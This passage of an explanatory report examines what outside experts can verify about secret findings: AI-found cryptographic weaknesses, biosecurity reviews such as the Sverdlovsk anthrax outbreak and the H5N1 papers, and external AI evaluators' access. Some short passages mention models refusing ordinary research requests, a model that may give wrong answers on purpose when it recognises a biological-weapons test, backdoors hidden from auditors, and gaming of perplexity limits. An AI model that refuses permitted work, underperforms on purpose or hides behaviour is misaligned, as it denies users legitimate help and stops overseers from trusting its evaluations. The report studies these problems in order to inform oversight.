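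By contrast, outsiders had nothing to test in the discoveries behind the NSA's warning two days later. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found the weaknesses separately, that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also moved the deadline for replacing their own vulnerable encryption several years earlier, to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the problem seriously.

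The British cyber agency's confirmation is useful support because the agency has capable cryptographers and no product to sell. But the agency relied on what the NSA had told it, so its statement is weaker evidence than an independent finding. Whitehouse, the agency's technology chief, expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin, and did not expect criminals to manage it.

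Others with inside knowledge could say little more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "something" that was a big deal but could not yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) collected this and other early reactions. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most significant event of their careers if they speak. He finds that academic cryptographers have largely kept silent and that NIST's one statement named no algorithms.

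Accounts conflict on whether any encryption has been broken. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Schneier's source told him that one common curve was broken.

Both accounts could be true. Cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds a method that takes less work than the designers promised, even if the method is still impractical. Suppose a cipher is meant to withstand 2^128 steps of work, and an attacker's computers can perform a billion billion steps a second. At that speed, the attack would take about 11 trillion years. If a new method needed only 2^100 steps, the cipher would count as broken, but the attacker would still need 40,000 years. If it needed 2^80 steps, the attacker would finish in two weeks. These figures are invented.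 The real number of steps is among the facts that the companies and the government have not released, and almost every question about urgency depends on it.

### Reading the NSA's list

Outside cryptographers could not examine the discovery itself, so they studied the wording of the NSA's advice. Within hours, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, published the most detailed reading, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). Like Schneier, he suspected a weakness in elliptic curves, specifically the common 256-bit ones. He noticed that the NSA's list did not flag RSA, an older algorithm. He also inferred that the attack did not need a quantum computer, because the NSA attributed the news to AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

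Part of the list has a more innocent explanation. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so a curve can be missing from its approved set without being insecure. Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, still found the wording slightly odd.

Bellovin thought Valsorda's analysis was the best he had seen, but called the evidence "tea leaves". He took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA probably depends on. He also raised the possibility that AI had proved factoring inherently hard. The NSA's list fits either explanation, though the two are very different.

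The agency has puzzled outsiders before. As Bellovin recounts, it urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and prepare for post-quantum algorithms. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes considered possible reasons for the 2015 advice, including a secret breakthrough against elliptic curves, but could not confirm any of them.

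### What outsiders can advise on meanwhile

Outside cryptographers can still give sound advice on the main decision. Organisations should list where they use the older algorithms, make those systems easy to update, and move to post-quantum ones. Quantum computers were already a reason to do this, and no plausible version of the secret would make it a mistake. Adversaries can store encrypted messages now and read them years later, so the information that must stay secret longest should move first. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he is not worried about who might read his Amazon purchases by then.

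Outsiders can also advise on how to make the change. Valsorda set out the order in which engineers should do the work, with temporary alternatives for systems that cannot move at once. Soghoian warned that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. Giving such advice doesn't require a security clearance, and people who run large systems may understand these problems better than the codebreakers do.

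A hospital that replaces its encryption in a month may suffer failures that a year of testing would have prevented. Whether the extra 11 months are worth the risk depends on how expensive the attack is, how quickly it is likely to improve, and which algorithms it affects. Outside cryptographers can say what the hospital should do under each assumption, but not which assumption is right. They also can't say with confidence that RSA is a safe stopgap, because that conclusion depends on how they interpret what the NSA left out. An official who has had a classified briefing could reasonably disregard their advice on these points.

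Outside cryptographers also cannot check the companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards. They have attacked those standards in public for years, which is good evidence that the standards are strong, but not that they would withstand a method outsiders have never seen. Anyone deciding how much to rely on the new standards would want to know how hard the companies had tried to break them.

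Outsiders could once hope to rediscover what an agency was hiding, as Biham and Shamir did in 1990, but that may become harder in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, which would also stop honest researchers trying to check the claim. The NSA has requested a pause in AI research on cryptography that also covers Google, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work once the government had classified it. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply.

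There is a serious case for some secrecy, since replacing the world's encryption will take years. OpenAI's Altman defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when", calling codebreaking a special case. But the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would carry on. If they are right, secrecy gives people limited time to replace the world's encryption, and its value depends on how much they replace in that time.

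Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. The National Research Council's committee and the Skipjack review offer precedents, and the Skipjack review also shows that the choice of question matters. A panel asked only whether the discovery is real would repeat what Whitehouse has already said. The panel would be more useful if it reported how urgent the problem is, which systems should move first, and whether the pause in research does more good than harm. It could publish these findings without revealing the method.

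## Biosecurity advisers: access through boards, panels and site visits

Biosecurity advisers can rarely test a claim as safely as a cryptographer, who can attack a doubtful cipher on a computer without endangering anyone. To check whether an altered flu virus spreads more easily, someone has to make the virus and infect animals with it, and it might escape from the laboratory. Advisers also cannot find out what a foreign weapons laboratory is doing by running experiments in their own country.

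Publishing a result can also do harm. Users can replace a broken cipher, but people can't replace their bodies, and a new vaccine takes time to make and distribute. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four signs that scientists should consider withholding some details of bird flu research: the work makes a virus more harmful or more easily spread, the danger is near, vaccines and drugs are inadequate, and misuse would take little further knowledge or skill. The board acknowledged that people may disagree about whether a paper shows these signs.

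Biosecurity advisers therefore depend heavily on what other people let them see.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city largely closed to foreigners. The Soviet government said the victims had caught it from contaminated meat and sick animals. American intelligence agencies came to believe that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Such a leak would suggest that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but permits defensive research.

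According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the agencies had secret satellite images and intercepted signals suggesting that roadblocks and decontamination trucks had surrounded the compound and that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence.

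Meselson read the intelligence reports and doubted them. Many relied on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. The agencies supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten infected cattle, which would explain why people kept dying for nearly two months. Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat would cause. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had reason to distrust the agencies, which had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated.

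The Soviet government held the best evidence on the anthrax outbreak and chose what to show Meselson. In 1986 it let him visit Moscow to talk to four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account in the United States, with examples of autopsy data. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it, though he also wanted a more thorough investigation.

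After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993 to investigate the outbreak, and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team used other sources. They obtained a list of 68 dead people that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also read names on gravestones, studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and asked survivors and relatives where each patient had lived and worked. This gave them usable data on 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

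The team knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and marked on a map where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell within a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind blew in this direction for most of Monday 2 April, but seldom during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began that Monday.

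The team concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day. It also found that people could fall fatally ill up to six weeks after inhaling the spores, so infected meat was not needed to explain the later deaths. Meselson had rightly questioned that part of the agencies' account, but he was mistaken in treating its weakness as evidence against a leak.

The weather records came from an American archive, but outsiders could not have located the source of the spores from those records alone, because they did not know where the victims had been. The Soviet doctors' presentations had not included that information. A visiting expert who can speak only to people the host has chosen may learn little more than the host wants known, and may make the host's story more credible.

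The team did not conduct interviews inside Compound 19 and, even after the site visits, could not say what its staff had been doing. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which was compatible with permitted defensive research. American analysts thought the amount must have been far larger, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to 10 kilograms. The most direct account of the compound's work came from an insider, Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme who had defected. He said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

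Meselson's advice seems to have had little effect on American policy, before or after he changed his mind. The Reagan administration kept accusing the Soviet Union throughout the 1980s. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted the accident to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992, four months before the team's first visit. The fieldwork was more useful to scientists who had distrusted both governments, because it gave them evidence they could check.

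### The FBI's anthrax files

Someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators in the autumn of 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher, who died in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. Its case rested partly on a genetic similarity between the spores in the letters and those in a flask Ivins kept at his laboratory.

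In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council for an independent review of the science in its anthrax investigation. The FBI hoped the reviewers would validate its findings, according to the Associated Press story *Scientific Review Of Anthrax Probe Extended*, carried by CBS News.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes how hard the evidence was to use. The FBI supplied about 9,000 pages without explaining in writing why it had run each analysis or how the results had contributed to its conclusions. The same set of samples often had different code numbers in different documents, and the FBI had blacked out some passages. It answered the committee's questions, but sometimes tersely, and it deflected some as intrusions into the criminal investigation, though the committee considered them scientific.

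On 27 October 2010 the committee sent the FBI a draft of its report for a security check. The FBI responded in December by sending 641 more pages and asking to brief the committee again, and the committee delayed publication by two months. Rush Holt, a congressman whose district included the mailbox used in the attacks, suspected that the FBI was trying to steer the committee towards the conclusion the FBI wanted.

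The late material revealed that investigators had collected samples at an overseas site where they suspected a terrorist group of producing anthrax. Some samples gave inconsistent signs of the strain used in the letters, although nobody could grow the bacteria from them. To investigate further, the committee would have had to read classified documents. It had agreed with the FBI that everything it considered would be open to the public, and it did not want to delay the report further. It therefore did not read the documents and recommended that someone else review them.

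The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source of the spores, but did not prove it. The Justice Department had overstated the link. The FBI's last briefing did not win the committee's endorsement, if that was the FBI's aim. Only a comparison with the October draft could show whether the briefing changed anything in the report.

Other outside scientists had seen more. According to the National Research Council, leading scientists and agency directors with top secret clearances had met regularly for several years to advise the FBI, and had handled classified material. They could judge the overseas evidence but not share it. When the committee published its report, it could put the FBI's documents in a public file, which let other scientists check its reasoning. But it could not comment on how classified information had influenced the investigation,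 according to the National Academies' press release on the review, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011).

By then the review could not change the main decision, because the Justice Department had closed the case in February 2010, a year before the report appeared and after only four of the committee's seven meetings. In its *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, the department replied that science alone rarely solves a case and that this one rested on the whole investigation. The FBI had not asked the committee to examine the non-scientific parts. Even if the committee's instructions had allowed it to advise on the suspect's guilt, that advice would have had no effect, although its criticisms could still improve future investigations.

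### Two papers on bird flu

Later in 2011 the government asked NSABB to read two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but is very dangerous when it does. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

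NSABB advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams, announced this on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The advice did not bind the authors or the journals. The editors were willing to consider cuts only if scientists who needed the full details could get them, and the government began looking for a way to provide them.

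In February 2012 the researchers presented more unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, whose participants favoured full publication. The researchers then revised their papers, and the government reconvened NSABB on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned the researchers, heard unpublished findings about how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified security briefing. One of the researchers explained that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. The board now voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

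NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, that the data might help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation against flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, because his altered virus appeared to be as harmful as the strain he had started with. They doubted that the data would be of much immediate help to people monitoring the virus.

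All 18 members had access to the same papers and briefings, so unequal access does not explain the split. The new information may have led the board to agree on Kawaoka's paper, but on Fouchier's they still disagreed about what the data meant. The board later described such assessments as "informed but subjective judgments".

The board's options had also changed. Officials told members in March that they were still looking for a secure way to share the full details. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that this effectively left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who still preferred December's compromise might have voted for publication without changing their mind about the risk. That makes the reversal weaker evidence of the effect of new information than it first appears.

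Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, wrote in a letter to NIH, leaked in April, that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

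Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that her staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from him. Osterholm said he had suggested other experts, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. She also said many members had told her that the security briefing was "thorough and helpful".

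The agenda did not determine every vote. Osterholm supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. But officials had chosen the speakers, the security briefers and the options, and it is impossible to know how much that swayed the other 12. Osterholm's complaint would have been easier to judge if the board had chosen some of the speakers itself.

The government accepted the new advice too. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins said the decision also took account of American law and international obligations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

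The December decision is better evidence of the board's influence than the April one. In December the board asked for cuts of a kind it had never recommended before, and the government adopted the idea. By April officials had several other reasons to favour publication, including the difficulty of building a system for restricted sharing.

In both reviews, the board became involved after the experiments were over, so it could advise on who should read about the viruses but not on whether anyone should make them. It urged the government to identify risky work early in the research instead of waiting for a finished manuscript.

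### A confidential review of experiments

The government began reviewing some experiments before paying for them, but it kept much of the process private. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review. Before funding work likely to produce a more dangerous version of a germ that could cause a pandemic, NIH had to refer the proposal to a group of federal experts, who advised on whether to go ahead.

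The department did not publish the reviewers' names or assessments. In February 2019 *Science* revealed that the reviewers had approved further flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Two outside experts, Tom Inglesby, who had served on the National Research Council's anthrax committee, and Marc Lipsitch, objected in the *Washington Post* that the public could not see why the government thought the benefits justified the risks. Officials said the proposals contained confidential information, which is a fair reason to withhold parts of a proposal but a weaker reason to withhold the government's reasoning.

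By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects. That could mean few scientists wanted to do such work, or that NIH referred too few of their proposals. Outside experts could not tell which, because they did not see the proposals NIH chose not to refer. That year, NSABB recommended that the government review a wider range of experiments and be more open about the process.

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Until the new policy was ready, the order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a germ more harmful or easier to spread. It also called for a public source of information about the affected projects, which would have given outsiders more information than the confidential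 review did. The government had not published a replacement policy when the deadline passed in September 2025, so outside experts still could not judge how future reviews would work.

### Biological tests of AI models

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish summaries of the results but generally withhold the most sensitive questions and answers, which might help an attacker. A policy adviser may therefore learn a model's score without knowing how hard the questions were or what kinds of mistakes the model made. Outside evaluators may see more, depending on how much access the companies give them.

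Even a complete set of scores would leave an important gap, because answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. Earlier public studies had mostly asked people to find information or write plans, and the few that involved laboratory work were small or short.

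The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, with a choice of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resembled stages in producing a virus, using a harmless one. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

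The trial's main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, and with a forecast by subject experts and people who had forecast accurately in the past.

| | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

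The experts overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them. This is a reason to be cautious about advice on biological risk from people who have seen only test scores, whether they are alarmed or reassured.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. So few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached almost every intermediate step. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

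The participants' experience suggests why the effect was not larger. The models often made mistakes in a DNA assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. People who used AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

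The trial used models with their safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers usually cannot get. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which also included experts in virology and national security. The board approved publication after considering the risks.

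The results went out of date quickly. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and could use OpenAI's GPT-5 only in about the last 15 days. The paper came out in February 2026. By December 2026, the newest model in the trial was more than 15 months old, and AI companies had released much more capable ones. Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. The researchers warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

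Repeating the trial with current models would take months, and the companies would probably have newer models by the time the results appeared. A company can start testing a model before releasing it, so it will usually have more recent evidence than an outside researcher. If an official asks whether the newest model would help a beginner, the outside expert can describe results from 2025, while the company can cite its latest test. The official has little reason to prefer the older evidence unless the expert can show that the company's test was badly designed, and a short summary of the test may not contain enough information to show this.

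Much of the missing information would be safe to publish. An adviser could judge a company's test far better knowing how many people took part, how experienced they were, what the comparison group could use, which version of the model they had, and whether its safety filters were on. Hong and colleagues published all of this without revealing dangerous instructions. The dangerous questions and answers could go to a smaller panel, as the unpublished flu papers went to NSABB, as long as the company did not choose all of the panel's members and speakers.

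## What external AI safety researchers can see, and how much access changes their findings

Anyone can send prompts to the AI models that companies sell. Researchers can study open-weight models more closely because the developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, along with most records of how they made them. How much this weakens outside advice depends on the question. Researchers have begun to measure the effect by giving auditors different amounts of access and comparing their findings.

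### The gap at the end of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress that included an unreleased model. The chart showed outsiders one score for that model, while the model's developers could prompt it, watch it work and look up how they had trained it.

Training records would help outsiders interpret good behaviour as well as bad. Companies report how their models score on safety tests, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A list of the training tasks might show whether it did. According to Charnock and colleagues, no leading company appeared by January 2026 to have given external evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as the topics and sources it had excluded.

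Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Brundage and colleagues note that this text, called the chain of thought, can reveal capabilities and risks that the final answer does not show. A model that fails a test on biological weapons may lack the knowledge, or it may have recognised the test and given a wrong answer on purpose, which its reasoning may show. Companies generally show customers a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

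Outsiders know even less about how a company deploys its models internally, including which tasks it gives them, what permissions they have, and who supervises them. Outsiders also don't see the company's plans, such as what it will train next or how much computing power it will give to safety work. An official drafting a rule that takes effect in a year needs some idea of the models it will cover, and companies' plans are probably the best guide.

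After an accident, much of the evidence is in logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by what they can obtain. A business that runs another company's model in its own systems has records of the instructions the model received and the tools it used. A regulator investigating afterwards typically has only the model's inputs and outputs, and needs the owner's cooperation to see more, so a corporate customer may understand an incident better than the government does.

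Cotra, who works at METR, writes that "massive information asymmetry" makes it hard for outside scientists to take part in debates about safety standards. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders need more evidence more urgently than more audits. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views. Rival companies would benefit too, because their researchers read one another's safety reports and often find too little practical detail to copy a method.

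### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its replies. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. White-box access opens the full internals, including activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its results).

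The table shows how Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions from during training, versions that do not refuse requests, and raw reasoning | Outline of training data, statements about internal tests, details of safety filters | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
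| AL2 | Word probabilities and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Exceptional jumps, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

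Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. The label "black-box" can mislead officials because it covers both using the public product and testing an unreleased version with its filters switched off.

Evaluators have often had less time than the 20 working days in the table, a figure that comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. External evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. When they wrote, they knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team what Anthropic calls employee-like access, but few groups have anything similar.

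Word probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This does not help if the evaluator doesn't think of the answer, or if the model could express the same idea in thousands of ways.

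More of one dimension of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Word probabilities save an evaluator time by reducing the number of samples needed, and good documentation does so by leaving less to work out. But a week is too short to read a large set of internal reports, and a backdoor (a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a certain phrase appears) can be very hard to find from outside, even with the full dataset.

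In 2023 and 2024, Benjamin Bucknall, Stephen Casper and others described what researchers could not do with only black-box access. Their arguments shaped the access categories used today, but companies have since replaced the models those arguments were based on.

### The case for equal access

Some external researchers argue for model access parity, which would let them use a company's best models at or near the same time as its employees. They want to work with the models as well as study them, because a system that writes code and runs experiments can speed up an evaluator's research as much as a developer's. In mid-2026 one supporter expected public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

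A lag of that length does little harm while successive models are similar, but it would matter more if AI were rapidly speeding up AI research. Supporters of parity illustrate this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In June 2028, the best internal models make software research 2.8 times as fast, while models three months older make it twice as fast. By February 2029, the multipliers are 84 and 9. An outside team using the older models, but otherwise identical to the company's, would drop from about 70% of the company's speed to about 11% with the same lag. This is one group's forecast, and supporters expect it to overstate the gap for outsiders because much of their work is not software.

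Even after a model is released, outsiders may be unable to train it for their own tasks or to afford to use it as much as the developer's employees do. Filters designed to stop misuse can also block research. In mid-2026, some safety researchers reported that newly released models refused ordinary requests related to their work.

A related argument is that people pay too much attention to whether someone is a company employee. Employment combines several things that a company could separate: access to models and records, computing power, knowledge of plans, a say in decisions, shares in the company, and a duty of confidentiality. A "partial insider" has only some of these. For example, an evaluator might see training records but own no shares. JASON's members were in a comparable position, with government clearances and university salaries.

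Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving outside researchers more access. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details of its design, and someone with its activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct part of it. A version without refusals could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, and notes on how to defeat the safety filters would be valuable to a thief. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

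Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators can run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on the premises. Companies can close accounts automatically and log what each evaluator opens. These precautions are more convincing for five evaluators than for 500, so security is a stronger argument against parity than against giving a few groups deep access. But a company that admits only a few evaluators has to choose them, and it may favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

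Another objection is that public models are good enough for much of the research. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, and most of what researchers know about how AI could escape human control does not depend on trade secrets. One well-connected outside researcher estimated that a company's private information would help him about as much as getting all semi-public information two and a half months early. Company employees he asked gave a similar median estimate.

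Some gaps are much larger than that average. OpenAI had an early form of its "reasoning" models by November 2023, but outsiders could not use one until September 2024. The same researcher thought the most important thing employees knew was how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try. Learning this had moderately changed some employees' view of the danger, while others said it had made little difference. Being two months behind may matter little for advice on general research priorities, but someone advising on whether to release a particular model may lack a fact that the decision depends on.

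### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI's November chart shows how a company can shape outside research by choosing what to disclose. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' progress, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

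The chart let outsiders estimate how fast pretraining loss was falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted trend lines to the results for OpenAI's released models. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as rare transparency and as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

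OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Outsiders don't have that sample, and they can't rerun the test or see whether the models would improve as quickly on other text. They also can't tell from the chart how much of the acceleration came from more computing power, better data, or AI systems helping with the research. Different causes would justify different policies. Acceleration from more computing power might justify a rule about chips or data centres, while acceleration from AI doing the research might justify limits on internal deployment.

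Within two weeks Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said that companies rarely share such data and that he was responding in kind. This is a small example of the process Grossman described, in which one party's disclosure makes another's silence look worse. Kaplan also explained that the measure has a serious weakness because it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which it later learns to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

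*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. An outsider who had only the loss figures would have seen almost no progress between the two.

A company could also manipulate its pre-training perplexity if a limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect subtler tricks to be harder to catch, and say auditors would need to read the company's training algorithms and datasets. They still favour the proposal as a start, and think a reasonable third party could fairly easily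 build a shared dataset for comparing companies.

Published figures attract attention because outsiders can analyse them, and the companies chose which figures to publish. By early December, METR, the AI Futures Project and several independent writers had all analysed perplexity. The number of AI agents working on each company's research and the share of computing power devoted to safety received no such scrutiny because the companies had not released comparable series. *Over eight months of progress in two* had earlier inferred a similar acceleration at Anthropic, again relying on capability scores that the company had measured, in this case for its Claude Mythos Preview model. This selection does not mean that the disclosed figures are wrong or that the companies meant to mislead anyone, and Pachocki listed several limitations himself.

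### Three simulated audits

Requests for more access rest partly on the assumption that auditors would find more with it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by building automated auditors. Each was a small neural network, called a probe, that learned a task from examples with known answers. They varied how deeply the probe could access a model, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

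In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, measured as the difference between its average predictions for each. The researchers trained 1,650 simple yes-or-no models on artificial data for this test. Asking more questions reduced the typical error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

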